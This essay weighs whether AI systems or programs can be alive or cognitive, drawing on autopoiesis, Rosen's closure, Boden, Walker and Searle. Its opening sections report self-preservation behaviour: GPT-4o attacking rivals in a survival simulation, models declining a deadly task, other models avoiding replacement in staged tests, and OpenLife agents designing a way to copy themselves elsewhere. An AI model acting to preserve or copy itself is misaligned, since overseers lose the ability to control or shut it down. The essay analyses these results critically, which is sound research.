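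Masumori and Ikegami take the drop in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign that its aggression under the original prompt reflected a genuine survival instinct. It could equally mean that the model was continuing whichever story the prompt had started. A mouse's need for food doesn't depend on how someone describes its situation. The reported averages and spreads also fit only six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably attacked five times out of six under one prompt and once out of six under the other. If the extra sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur about 8% of the time.

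In another test, the prompt told agents to collect some treasure. When a safe path was available, GPT-4o always complied. When the only path crossed a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly, GPT-4o and three other models complied in a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Refusing could show a wish to survive, but a model might also refuse because it reasons that a dead agent can't collect anything. Other researchers have found that some language models act to avoid replacement in staged scenarios, and those results are hard to interpret for the same reason.

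*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) uses money where this simulation uses a number for energy. Six agents ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks, with memories that carried over between sessions. Every call to a language model used up part of a budget, and the researchers counted an empty budget as death. No agent earned enough to keep going before the starting balance of $600 ran out. From 9 May 2026 the researchers provided a basic income of $15 a day. In June one agent, called sami, sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5.

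The agents adapted to their budgets. At first the software woke sami every five minutes, even at night, and sami spent much of its money waking up only to go back to sleep. Later the agents could set their own intervals. They also designed a procedure that could let an agent survive a power cut, by moving an encrypted copy of it to another computer if the rest of the group agreed that its host had failed.

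It is hard to say how much of this came from the agents. The software originally instructed them not to pursue self-preservation. In late April the researchers removed that instruction and told the agents they were artificial life living in the real world. Unprompted activity then rose steeply, and Masumori and colleagues admit that they can't separate the effect of the new wording from anything that emerged by itself. The agents' failure to earn a living also has more than one possible explanation. Phone checks and tests for human users shut them out of many ways to make money, but the researchers also found that a model able to solve a given problem is much worse at finding the problems it must solve to keep itself going.

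The stakes in Sugarscape are entirely assigned. When an agent "dies", the simulation stops prompting the model for its moves, but the model itself is unaffected. In OpenLife, the scarcity is real, because running the models costs money whatever the researchers decide. But death is still assigned, because an agent's memory files survive when its budget runs out. Somebody could pay the bill a year later and the agent would carry on, much as the researchers kept the agents going with an allowance.

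The fact that somebody else set an agent's stakes doesn't show that they aren't real, since a mouse didn't choose to need food either. The mouse's stakes are real because a mouse that stops eating loses the body it eats with. An engineer could arrange something similar for an agent by keeping its only memory in chips that go blank without power, so that an empty budget would destroy the agent. But the agent would be no better at looking after itself than before, so the change would make it more fragile without making it much more like an organism.

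### What the energy is for

Bekkers and Ciaunica instead distinguish the mouse from the machine by what each uses energy to maintain. An organism uses energy to maintain the body that takes it in, and its boundary breaks down if that work stops. A data centre, they write, "consumes energy to maintain a simulation", and nothing is at stake for the hardware if the program stops.

They combine this claim about energy with a theory they call Biological Idealism, in which conscious experience is fundamental, matter is how it appears from outside, and a living, self-producing body is what an individual mind looks like to others. They need the theory to conclude that no current AI is conscious and that unplugging one does it no harm. A reader who thinks that everything is physical can accept the claim about energy without the theory, but that claim wouldn't show by itself that a data centre isn't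 conscious.

Taken alone, the claim is partly right because structures do tend to decay once metabolism stops, but the rate depends heavily on the conditions. Most of the dried *C. elegans* larvae that Shatilovich and colleagues kept at room temperature were dead after about ten days, while those at −80 °C lasted at least 480 days. *Modelling extreme desiccation tolerance in a marine tardigrade* proposes a formula that predicts survival solely from how long an animal has been dry. Nonliving things also decay, sometimes much more slowly. A granite boulder needs no energy to keep its shape, and it keeps it far longer than a dead mouse does.

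A fairer test is to compare the same structure with its energy supply on and off. A mouse at body temperature needs a running metabolism to keep from decaying. A processor lasts about as well switched off as on, and perhaps better, because heat and current gradually wear it out. Organisms also spend energy on repair when they revive. Cannone and colleagues note that mosses emerging from under a glacier can die because repair requires so much respiration, although some of the mosses they studied recovered after six centuries under the ice.

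A computer's ordinary working memory is an exception. It stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so it has to rewrite its contents many times a second. So some of a data centre's energy does maintain a pattern that would otherwise disappear. Bekkers and Ciaunica argue that upkeep like this doesn't count if the parts arrive ready-made and somebody else designed the control system. The memory can restore a charge, but it can't build a new storage cell when one fails. They say their standard doesn't depend on carbon, so a silicon system that made its own components and boundary from raw matter could meet it.

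### Leaving the power on and withdrawing repair

Cutting the power is a poor test of whether a system can maintain itself, because a mouse can't maintain itself without a supply of energy either. A harder test for the machine is to leave the power on but have no engineers maintain or repair it.

A mouse with food and water maintains itself without an engineer. It heals its cuts and replaces the lining of its gut every few days. It may live for about two years, more than a hundred times as long as most of the cells in that lining. This test applies to the dried tardigrade only after it has water again. A virus particle would fail the test because it cannot repair itself outside a cell.

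Large computers break down often. When Meta was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to its 2024 account. That is one interruption for about every 2,100 days that a single processor runs. If each interruption had permanently disabled one processor and Meta had replaced none, then at a constant failure rate per processor, about 16% would be gone after a year and half after four years.

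Half of the cluster remains after four years, which is longer than most mice live, so how long a system lasts is the wrong thing to measure. The mouse outlives most of its parts because it keeps making new ones, while the cluster cannot replace the parts it loses.

Meta reported that software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant manual work. Such software can restart a calculation from saved data and leave out a faulty machine. But it relies on spare machines that people built and installed, and the spares eventually run out. The Truss Link robot that swapped a "dead" bar for another had the same limitation.

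OpenLife's agents did better with software than with anything else. One of their background processes writes missing programs and sends a human requests for whatever it can't build. Humans also repaired failures throughout the twelve-week run, so the run is not evidence that the agents could have managed without help.

Self-copying programs come closest to passing. Nobody repairs the programs in Tierra, but intact ones replace damaged ones, so the population outlives its members, as a population of mice does. This continues only while the computer running the programs works, and nothing they do affects whether it works. To pass, a computing centre would have to make its own replacement processors, which would require a chip factory whose machines would also break down.

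## Whether life requires a system to produce and maintain itself

Many philosophers and theoretical biologists would say that an organism is something that continuously makes itself, and that making copies is secondary. On this view, a mule is alive even though it almost never has offspring, because it heals its cuts and replaces its blood and skin over a life that can last more than thirty years. The Cornell robot and the programs in Tierra would not count as alive, because they copy themselves without making any of the machinery they run on.

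One could reply that a mule reproduces on a smaller scale, because many of its cells divide. But most of the neurons in its brain will never divide again, and they stay alive for decades.

*Is Metabolism Necessary?* (Boden, 1998) explains how Maturana and Varela, who also put reproduction second, thought reproduction could have begun. The first cells may have maintained themselves without being able to reproduce. If an outside force broke a cell in two, both halves could survive as long as the processes that sustained it were spread throughout the cell. Any change that made cells easier to break this way would have left more cells with that change, until the dividing cells crowded out the rest. Other researchers think self-copying molecules came before cells, and the question is unsettled. Whichever came first may not be what makes something alive now.

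Boden also describes some odd results of making evolution part of the definition of life. An engineered organism that for some deep reason could not vary would not count as alive, even if it fed, grew and healed. Creationism, the belief that God made each species separately, would be self-contradictory, because a creature that had not evolved could not be a living thing. Yet biologists' ample evidence against creationism does not come from the definition of life.

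### A membrane that repairs itself

Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, illustrated self-production with a computer simulation of a very simple "cell". It takes place on a two-dimensional grid and has three kinds of particle, called substrate (S), catalyst (K) and links (L). Three reactions drive it:

| Reaction | What happens |
|---|---|
| K + 2S → K + L | A catalyst turns two nearby substrate particles into a link and is itself unchanged |
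| Lₙ + L → Lₙ₊₁ | A link joins a chain of *n* links |
| L → 2S | A link falls apart into substrate |

The catalyst turns nearby substrate into links, which join into chains. Sometimes a chain closes around the catalyst and forms a membrane. Substrate can pass through the membrane, but the catalyst and loose links cannot, so the catalyst keeps making new links inside. When a link in the membrane falls apart, one of the loose links held inside can drift into the gap and close it.

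McMullin (1997) compared the 1974 algorithm with the results printed alongside it and found significant discrepancies. When McMullin and Varela rebuilt the model in *Rediscovering computational autopoiesis*, they found that the published algorithm lacked a necessary rule, which they recovered only by reading unpublished source code for an early version. The rule stops a loose link from bonding while it is next to an existing chain. Without it, the links inside the membrane bond with each other, and few are left to fill a gap. After they restored the rule, membranes formed and persisted as the 1974 paper had described.

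The missing rule shows how easily a description of self-repair can leave out something essential, though it doesn't count against the idea of autopoiesis. Besides making parts, joining them and letting them decay, the system has to keep some parts loose until it needs them. In this model, the programmers supplied the rule that does this.

Nowak (2023), in *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative*, notes that computers are not autopoietic because they don't regenerate their hardware, but worries that the definition might count the membrane program as an organism. According to Boden, Maturana and Varela did not regard the simulation as alive, because they counted a system as living only if its autopoiesis takes place in physical space. The simulated catalyst stays inside the membrane because the program checks whether a chain occupies the next square, not because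 the membrane physically holds it in. The physical-space condition also partly answers Nowak's complaint that some social theorists call families and political parties autopoietic, since a party may keep itself going by recruiting members but doesn't build a body.

Dried and frozen animals are a harder problem for Maturana and Varela. They held that a living system disintegrates and dies when it loses its autopoiesis, so they allowed no interruptions. Yet the tardigrades that were revived after thirty years in a freezer had stopped producing themselves, as far as anyone could measure, and they later laid eggs. It seems unreasonable to save the definition by saying that the animals died and new ones began when they thawed. Boden allows metabolism to pause if the organism can still resume it. This fits the evidence better, and it doesn't make a switched-off computer count as living, because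 the computer won't make its own parts when someone switches it on again.

### Three things "metabolism" can mean

Boden prefers to ask about metabolism, partly because she finds Maturana and Varela's prose tortuous. She distinguishes three senses of the word.

The weakest sense of metabolism is dependence on energy. Langton and Ray pointed out that their virtual creatures meet this condition, since they disappear if the computer loses power. Boden adds, in the shorter journal version of her paper (1999), that such creatures exist physically in a computer's electronics but have no bodies.

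A stronger sense requires that a system have its own supply of energy and use it for its own behaviour. Around 1950 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two small battery-powered robots, Elmer and Elsie, that crawled around and stopped what they were doing to recharge. Boden accepts that robots like these could count as alive in this sense. The sense seems too broad, though, because a clockwork toy also uses a limited store of energy to move around. Walter's robots could also recharge themselves, but neither they nor the toy could replace a worn gear.

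The strongest sense, which biologists normally use, requires a system to use matter and energy to build and maintain its own body. Living cells break down some molecules and build others, get rid of waste, and store energy in a few molecules, such as ATP, that can power many processes. The stored energy lets a cell survive when there is nothing to take in.

| | Depends on energy | Has its own supply to spend | Builds and maintains its body |
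|---|---|---|---|
| Program in Tierra | Yes | No | No |
| Norn in *Creatures* | Yes | Simulated | Simulated |
| Elmer and Elsie | Yes | Yes | No |
| Laptop on battery power | Yes | Yes, until it runs down | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Norns come from *Creatures*, a 1990s computer game. Each norn has a small neural network for a brain and a biochemistry of 255 "chemicals", whose reactions represent digestion, poisoning and antibody production. Their main designer, Steve Grand, regarded them as primitive forms of life, and some players mourned when one died. Boden replies that the game contains no actual glucose and so no actual metabolism. She does accept that norns really learn, because their behaviour changes with their individual histories.

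Boden defines a body as something that a metabolism creates and maintains, so a robot made of metal and plastic doesn't have one. In her view, such a robot isn't alive, and neither is a pacemaker, although it works inside a living person. But she doesn't require life to be based on carbon, and she thinks a robot that built and maintained itself using some exotic chemistry might well be alive. She saw no sign of such a robot in the artificial-life research of her time.

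Boden argues that metabolism should stay on the list of what life requires, even though scientists do revise such lists. She says that biochemistry has only made metabolism look more important, and that the only reason to drop it is a functionalist view of life, which assumes what it is supposed to prove. She is right that a functionalist can't simply assume that organization is enough. But Cleland and Chyba's point about common ancestry applies here too, since all known organisms may have metabolism because they inherited it, not because life requires it. Boden therefore has a good reason to keep metabolism on the list for now, but this doesn't establish her conclusion that life inside a computer is impossible.

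### Jonas on metabolism and need

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas tried to explain why building a body should matter more than the other things organisms do by comparing an organism with an engine. Fuel passes through an engine, which remains the same piece of metal whether it is running or not. Food becomes part of the organism that eats it, so the organism is not a fixed machine that food passes through.

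An organism can outlast the matter it contains at any moment, but only by constantly taking in more. Jonas called this "needful freedom". He thought purpose begins here, because something that has to keep acting in order to exist can succeed or fail for itself. In the 1940s the founders of cybernetics had described target-seeking torpedoes as purposeful. Jonas objected that such a machine only carries out its makers' purpose, because it has no need of its own that depends on hitting the target.

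The comparison with an engine fits computers well, because electricity powers a processor without becoming part of it. Bekkers and Ciaunica make much the same point about what a mouse and a data centre each use energy to maintain.

Jonas's step from need to purpose is less secure. A flame, like an organism, has no fixed body for its fuel to pass through, yet it doesn't seem to have purposes. An organism differs from a flame in regulating itself, but a thermostat also regulates, so regulation alone isn't enough. Perhaps purpose requires a system to regulate the processes that make it, which would exclude both the flame and the thermostat. That is a reasonable account of why eating matters to a bacterium in a way that charging doesn't matter to a phone. Jonas also attributed a degree of inwardness to all organisms, but metabolism isn't evidence of experience.

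### Rosen's closed loop

Robert Rosen's 1959 paradox confused a machine with the function it carries out, but he later developed a more substantial argument that an organism is "closed to efficient causation". *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues, 2010) explains that this means an organism must itself produce all the catalysts it needs, and calls this part of Rosen's theory uncontroversial.

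"Efficient cause" is Aristotle's term for whatever makes a thing, as opposed to the material it is made from. In a car plant, steel is the material cause of a door, and the press that stamps it is the efficient cause. The press itself was made in another factory. Rosen's idea is that an organism can take in materials from outside but must produce its own efficient causes.

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, present the theory as three equations and give a rough biological reading of them:

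| Equation | Rosen's name for it | Rough meaning in a cell |
|---|---|---|
| *B* = *f*(*A*) | Metabolism | Enzymes and other structures, *f*, turn food and energy, *A*, into the cell's chemical network, *B* |
| *f* = Φ(*B*) | Repair | A repair process, Φ, uses that network to make new enzymes |
| Φ = *B*(*f*) | Replication | The network makes the repair process |

Rosen included the equation for repair because enzymes don't last. But something has to make Φ too, and if that were a new process, another process would have to make it, and so on without end. Rosen avoided this regress by having *B*, which the cell already makes, produce Φ. He called this step "replication", but it doesn't involve offspring, so a sterile mule satisfies the equations as well as a horse does.

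Rosen also claimed that no computer program can model this loop. *B* has two roles, since *f* makes it and it makes Φ. He held that in anything computable, a part with two roles splits into two separate parts. Something must then make the second *B*, and the regress returns. Letelier and his co-workers argued in 2003 that autopoietic systems are a special case of Rosen's, and therefore that no program could properly simulate them. This would include the 1974 membrane.

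Mossio and colleagues answer with a counterexample. They write the equations in the lambda calculus, a notation for computation in which any expression can act as a function, as the input to a function or as its output. Writing (*fA*) for *f* applied to *A*, they substitute the equations into one another and get a single condition on *f*:

*f* = ((*fA*)*f*)(*fA*)

Let *G* be the operation that takes any *x* and forms ((*xA*)*x*)(*xA*). The condition is then *f* = *Gf*, so *G* must leave *f* unchanged. The lambda calculus has a standard operator, Y, that gives such an *f* for any *G*, because Y*G* = *G*(Y*G*). Setting *f* = Y*G* solves the equation, and *B* and Φ follow from *f*. The loop then resembles three programs that each generate the next, a kind of circularity that programmers use routinely and call recursion.

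A computer running this solution loops forever without returning a result, because it has to work out *f* applied to *A* before it can finish working out *f*. Mossio and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the theory of computation has always included programs that never halt. They say Rosen's proof might survive if "computable" covered only programs that always finish.

Even that wouldn't save his claim about the three equations. Take a function *X* that returns itself for any input, which a programmer can write in two lines. If *f*, *B* and Φ are all *X*, then *f*(*A*) = *B*, Φ(*B*) = *f* and *B*(*f*) = Φ, and every step finishes at once. But *X* doesn't use its food or make anything new, so it isn't a metabolism. The equations are too easy to satisfy to explain what separates organisms from machines. Mossio and colleagues claim only that a solution exists, and leave it to biologists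 to find one that resembles a cell. They also doubt that Rosen's last equation fits biology. If Φ corresponds to nucleic acids, *f* is the wrong ingredient, because cells use enzymes to make nucleic acids but don't make them out of enzymes.

Some of Rosen's defenders argued that his loop is "impredicative", meaning that it defines something in terms of a collection that includes that thing, and that nothing impredicative is computable. Mossio and colleagues reply that the loop is merely recursive, and that programmers already use impredicative systems that are computable. Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, who had made the argument, accepted in 2008 that impredicative definitions needn't be uncomputable. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects instead to Rosen's starting point, which treats organisms as if time and material made no difference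 to them. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2024), in *Closing the Loop*, add time to a descendant of Rosen's theory and present the result as a computational model of autopoiesis, anticipation and adaptation.

Mossio and colleagues concede that life is not computable in one sense. Rosen distinguished simulating a system from modelling it, and a model in his sense must have the same arrangement of efficient causes as the original. The only efficient cause in a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, is the head that reads and writes its tape, and no Turing machine built so far makes its own head. But this is a fact about hardware that can be established without Rosen's theorem. It also leaves open the possibility that a different kind of machine could make all its own working parts.

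Closure can't be absolute. Two human enzymes need vitamin B12, which no animal makes. We rely on bacteria for it, so we import part of our catalysts. Any usable version of Rosen's requirement has to allow a few imports, and there may be no exact number at which a system stops qualifying. Still, a program imports its entire processor, while a human makes thousands of different enzymes and imports only a handful of vitamins.

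### Simulated digestion and real copying

The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee argued in 1989 that simulations and realizations of life differ in kind, so making a simulation more accurate doesn't bring it closer to being a realization. An artificial heart pumps blood even though it only crudely resembles a real heart. A computer model of a heart pumps no blood, however accurate it is, and a simulated metabolism likewise doesn't metabolize anything.

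Langton replied that life is "a property of the organization of matter", so the kind of matter is irrelevant. His best example was a program in which simulated birds, called boids, follow simple rules for staying close to their neighbours without hitting them. He said that although boids aren't birds, their flocking is real flocking. In 1992, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober drew a related lesson from functionalism about the mind, arguing that biological properties don't depend on one particular physical make-up, so we shouldn't expect a definition of life to mention DNA or carbon.

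Sober's lesson is sound, but it isn't enough to show that a program can be alive. Hearts can be made of muscle or plastic, but both kinds have to move blood. Langton's example succeeds because flocking is a pattern of relative positions, and boids have positions on a screen. Metabolism, however, converts some materials into others, so a functionalist can allow any materials to be used but must still require some.

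Functionalists have a much stronger case when the process involves the program's own code, because a Tierra program really copies itself, as a pattern of electric charges in a memory chip.

A sceptic might say that "copying" is only our description of what the chip does. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue similarly about consciousness in *From Maps to Metabolism*, claiming that the physical facts alone don't determine which computation a device performs, because someone has to choose which states to count and where the system ends. Thompson (1997) gives a reason to resist this view in biology. Three-letter stretches of DNA specify particular amino acids through molecular interactions, without anyone interpreting them. The same holds in Tierra. The computer runs the copy as it ran the original, whether or not anyone is watching, and a lineage that copies faster takes over the memory. Thompson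 still rejects the view that a purely computational medium could contain life.

A cell copies DNA by assembling a new strand from small molecules, most of which it made itself. Copying code adds no parts to the chip, because the program only changes the state of memory cells that a factory made.

The functionalist can make a stronger case with a program that keeps three copies of itself in memory, compares them constantly, and corrects any bit on which one copy differs from the other two. This program maintains a physical pattern that would otherwise decay. That makes it a better candidate for life than a norn with 255 simulated chemicals, and Maturana and Varela's requirement that a living system exist in physical space doesn't obviously exclude it, since memory chips are in physical space.

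Rosen's requirement does exclude the program. The program maintains its own text, but the processor makes every comparison and correction, and the program depends on someone else to make and repair the processor. A functionalist could answer that the processor is part of the program's world, like the laws of chemistry, which no cell makes either. But a processor has to be manufactured and eventually wears out, which makes it much more like an enzyme than a law of chemistry.

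This dependence might be easier to reduce if replicators could arise without a specially designed computer. *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution* examines the conditions under which self-replicators could emerge under real physics, rather than under invented rules that may be hard to implement physically.

Chemists are trying to build cells. Stano (2023), in *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life*, describes synthetic cells between about 0.1 and 10 micrometres across, which researchers assemble from lipids, proteins, nucleic acids and sometimes compounds unknown in nature. Stano judges that none is alive yet. Many researchers want their cells to make a drug on command. Stano calls these cells allopoietic because they produce something other than themselves. Other researchers want cells that maintain themselves and respond to their surroundings in ways nobody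 specified. Such a cell would be artificial but would meet the standard that programs fail, so the standard doesn't exclude systems merely because people made them. Maturana and Varela likewise accepted that people could create a living system.

### Walker's view that technology is life

The astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker thinks it is a mistake to search for a self-producing individual. In *AI Is Life*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, she argues that definitions of life have trouble with cases such as viruses and fire because they apply to individuals instead of lineages. She proposes counting as life every object that the universe can produce only through evolution and selection.

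On this definition, ChatGPT is life, as a raven is, because both depended on things that came before them. Ravens required dinosaurs and feathers, and ChatGPT required primates that developed language. Walker also uses the word "technology" to include wings, eyes and the machinery cells use to translate genes into proteins. Ravens did not choose their designs as engineers do, but she regards human choice as a more directed form of selection, carried out by creatures that selection produced. She compares the proposal to Newton's unexpected discovery that things as different as the Moon and a falling object obey the same law.

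She is surely right about the history. Planets without life don't produce microscopes, and a screwdriver found on Mars would be overwhelming evidence that something had lived there or visited. But like a footprint or a fossil, the screwdriver would be evidence about whatever produced it, and that doesn't show that the screwdriver itself is alive.

Walker herself distinguishes "life" from being "alive", which she defines as actively carrying out evolution and selection. Her example of something that is life without being alive is a dead cat, and by her definition a pencil is life as well. The title of her essay therefore claims less than it seems to, because it puts AI in a category that also includes pencils and dead cats. Timothy Jackson makes nearly the same point in a less surprising way when he says that computers belong to the lineage of life but are not organisms.

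Whether a machine is alive in Walker's second sense depends on whether it takes part in evolution. Avida's populations would qualify more easily than a language model, because engineers design and train the model's successors. The mule is again a difficult case. Walker could answer that the mule's lineage is what is alive, since she holds that we are "lineages, not individuals". But a vet deciding whether a particular mule is dead would still need to know whether its body was maintaining itself.

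The comparison with Newton would be more convincing if it came with a law. Newton's law applied the same formula to the Moon and to a stone, and astronomers could check the result. Walker hopes for laws of life that would predict what life elsewhere is like, but the essay doesn't state one. Without such a law, grouping ravens with chatbots is a choice about words. A raven still differs physically from the servers that run ChatGPT, because it grows its own new feathers when it moults and the servers need a technician to repair them.

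## Whether a computer can be cognitive without being alive

A server that needs a technician to repair it may not be alive, but it could still be cognitive. Whether it is depends partly on the definition of "cognitive." Researchers use at least three, and the same computer can meet one and fail another.

### Three definitions and one supercomputer

Many cognitive scientists define cognition as information processing. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* (Schlicht, 2018) describes the standard version, in which the mind works like a digital computer, manipulating internal representations of the world to turn sensory input into bodily action. The idea owes much to the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts, who showed in 1943 that networks of idealized neurons can carry out logical operations such as AND and OR. *Plural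 Embodiment(s) of Mind* (Ceruti and Damiano, 2018) describes how this grew into the view that a mind is like software, which could run equally well on a brain or on other hardware.

This definition is too broad without further conditions. Schlicht points out that if carrying information were enough, even tree rings would count as representations, because they carry information about the tree's age.

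A narrower definition, which this report adopts, requires a system to use information to guide its behaviour flexibly. A Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, responds to its surroundings but not flexibly. When the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outward and close the steam valve a little, and the governor can't respond in any other way. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) point out in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* that a mathematician can describe the governor's motion as a computation, but that this description doesn't turn the governor into a computer.

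Other researchers define cognition as making sense of a world that matters to the system. *Toward aitiopoietic cognition* describes this as turning neutral stimuli into distinctions that matter to the system's continued existence. Sugar, for example, matters to a bacterium because the bacterium will starve without food.

Suppose a supercomputer runs a weather model on Monday. The model takes in measurements of temperature, pressure and wind, divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and calculates how the air in each box will change. New measurements correct its estimate of the atmosphere's state every few hours, but they don't change how it calculates, and it predicts storms without acting on them. On Tuesday the same computer runs a learning agent that operates the gates of a reservoir. The agent opens a gate, measures the water level downstream and adjusts its own settings according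 to the result. When a landslide blocks one channel, the agent learns to use another.

| | Information processing | Flexible control | Sense-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer running the weather model | Yes | No | No |
| Same supercomputer running the learning agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Watt governor | Only on a very loose reading | No | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes, within a narrow range | Yes |

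The computer has the same processors and runs at the same speed on both days, so neither can explain why only Tuesday's system controls anything. The difference lies in the program and the connection to the gates. Speed matters somewhat, because an agent that took a month to respond to a flood would be useless. But a computer a thousand times faster would only produce Monday's forecast sooner or in finer detail.

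### The argument from performance

Functionalists hold that cognition depends on what a system does and how it is organized. If someone reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella, we say they have drawn an inference from what they know. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) use this example in *Transforming Agency* to set out the functionalist case, which they don't accept. A language model can draw the same inference without ever having seen rain, just as the person drew it without having seen that day's rain.

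Test results make the argument hard to dismiss. Barandiaran and Almendros report that leading language models match or outperform people on many tests of reasoning and common sense, and often do better than average specialists at particular medical tasks.

High scores on such tests are better evidence of information processing than of flexible control, because a system can answer a fixed question without adapting its behaviour to changing circumstances. The OpenLife agents of 2026 provide some evidence of flexible control, since they adapted to their budgets. However, they were much worse at finding problems worth solving than at solving the ones they were given.

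Performance alone isn't enough to make a computer cognitive. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and simply looks up the next line. It would talk as well as a person without working anything out. Nobody could build it, because there are far too many possible conversations, but the example shows that two systems can give the same answers in very different ways. Functionalists can accept this, since they care about organization as well as results, but they then have to show that a computer arrives at its answers in something like the right way. Unfamiliar puzzles help with this, because a machine can't look up a solution that nobody has stored.

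### Searle's room and the systems reply

John Searle argues that a computer could perform as if it understood a language without understanding it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines himself in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him slips of paper with Chinese writing, which he can't read. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it gives as a response, and passes them back. Chinese readers outside think the replies come from a native speaker, yet Searle doesn't understand a word. He concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because a computer running one does only what he does in the room.

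According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that this only moves the system into his head. One brain would then be running two processes, and when the English speaker says he doesn't understand Chinese, he can speak only for himself. If someone asked in Chinese whether he understood the language, the answer would be yes.

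Barandiaran and Almendros raise a different doubt about the room, based on its scale. They estimate how many operations GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needs to summarize a 1,750-token essay in 250 tokens. They count one operation per token for each of the model's 175 billion parameters, or 350 trillion operations for all 2,000 tokens. A person who took ten seconds over each operation and worked 40 hours a week would need about 500 million years. They suggest that an intuition about a man with a rulebook may not be reliable at this scale.

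That is a fair warning about the intuition, but it doesn't show that the room understands anything. Searle could say that a billion steps without understanding are no better than ten. His critics could say the same about neurons, since no single neuron understands Chinese.

Searle's argument also leaves room for cognition in the broad sense. The man and his rulebook give fitting answers to questions, which is flexible control of a sort, but Searle objects that understanding is still missing. He didn't think that only living things could understand. He allowed that an artificial system might understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and claimed only that a program by itself doesn't provide them.

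### Maturana and Varela's equation of living with knowing

Maturana and Varela, who defined life by self-production, tied cognition to life much more closely than Searle did. Maturana (1970) wrote in *Biology of Cognition* that cognition "is a biological phenomenon and can only be understood as such". In their view, living systems are cognitive systems, and to live is to know something about the world.

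They reasoned that a system that has to keep producing itself can't treat everything around it alike. Some chemicals help sustain it and others damage it, and this difference exists only because of how the system is built. Khachouf, Poletti and Pagnoni (2013), in *The embodied transcendental*, explain how this works in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. When its whip-like flagella turn anticlockwise, it swims straight, and when they turn clockwise, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Receptors in its membrane respond to chemicals outside and alter how often it tumbles, so that on average it moves towards nutrients and away from toxins. If it has receptors for only three substances, its world consists only of those three, because it can't detect anything else.

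This view has the same origin as the view that the mind is software. According to Ceruti and Damiano, McCulloch came to think that genes couldn't specify most of the brain's wiring, which had to develop through experience. Heinz von Foerster, who had worked with him, then redefined computation as anything a living system does to preserve itself. Maturana and Varela developed this idea further and gave up the comparison with computers.

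Equating life with cognition combines the claim that everything alive is cognitive with the claim that everything cognitive is alive. Only the second claim would prevent a computer that isn't alive from being cognitive, and facts about bacteria can't establish it, because they concern what living things do. *Modeling Autopoiesis and Cognition with Reaction Networks* argues that a self-producing system in a changing environment needs some form of cognition, since it has to know which action will compensate for which disturbance. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that anything able to compensate for disturbances must produce itself.

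Maturana and Varela's concepts also apply to things that aren't alive. A system's cognitive domain, in their terms, is the range of interactions it can undergo without falling apart. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* works out the complete cognitive domain of a glider, a pattern of five cells that travels across a cellular automaton. If a glider can have a cognitive domain, then having one doesn't show that a system is alive in the physical sense that Maturana and Varela required. It also requires much less of a system than learning to operate the gates of a reservoir.

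### Bourgine and Stewart's membrane

Paul Bourgine and John Stewart challenged the claim that everything self-producing is cognitive. They designed a mathematical model of a closed membrane in a fluid, which Khachouf and colleagues describe. It has four kinds of component and works as follows:

1. Component A passes through the membrane from outside.
2. Inside, two A's combine to make one B. The C's that form the membrane catalyse this reaction.
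3. The C's gradually decay into D's, which drift away and leave holes.
4. A B that touches the edge of a hole turns into a C and helps to close it.

The membrane lasts as long as repair keeps up with decay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has 1,000 C's and that ten of them decay every minute. If ten B's reach the holes every minute, the membrane holds. If A becomes scarce and only six B's arrive, the membrane loses four C's a minute. The C's also catalyze the production of B, so losing them slows that production and makes repair harder. Once there are too many holes or they are too large, the structure collapses.

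This system makes its own components and boundary, so Bourgine and Stewart count it as autopoietic. But it can't respond to a shortage of A, as a bacterium might by swimming to a place with more A or slowing its own decay. They hold that cognition requires a loop from sensing to action, and this system uses A only as raw material, not as a signal. They conclude that a system can produce itself without being cognitive.

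Michel Bitbol and Pier Luigi Luisi reached a similar conclusion from the example of a liposome, a tiny bubble with a membrane of fatty molecules. A precursor of those molecules in the surrounding water sticks to the membrane, splits and becomes part of it, so the bubble grows and eventually divides. Bitbol and Luisi accept that the liposome is autopoietic but deny that it is cognitive, because it has no metabolism with which to select what it needs from its surroundings.

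The philosopher Evan Thompson suggested that this may be a disagreement about terms. If autopoiesis requires a complex metabolic network, neither the membrane nor the liposome is autopoietic, and life can still be equated with cognition. This reply raises the standard for autopoiesis, so nothing the two models do can count against the equation.

The models show self-production without cognition, but the definition that goes with Bourgine and Stewart's model also allows cognition without self-production, which is what a computer would need. Bourgine (2010), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, calls a system cognitive if and only if its sensory inputs trigger actions in a specific way that satisfies a viability constraint. This definition doesn't mention self-production, and he concludes that a system can be "cognitive without being autopoietic". He requires both autopoiesis and cognition for life,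 so a machine could be cognitive without being alive.

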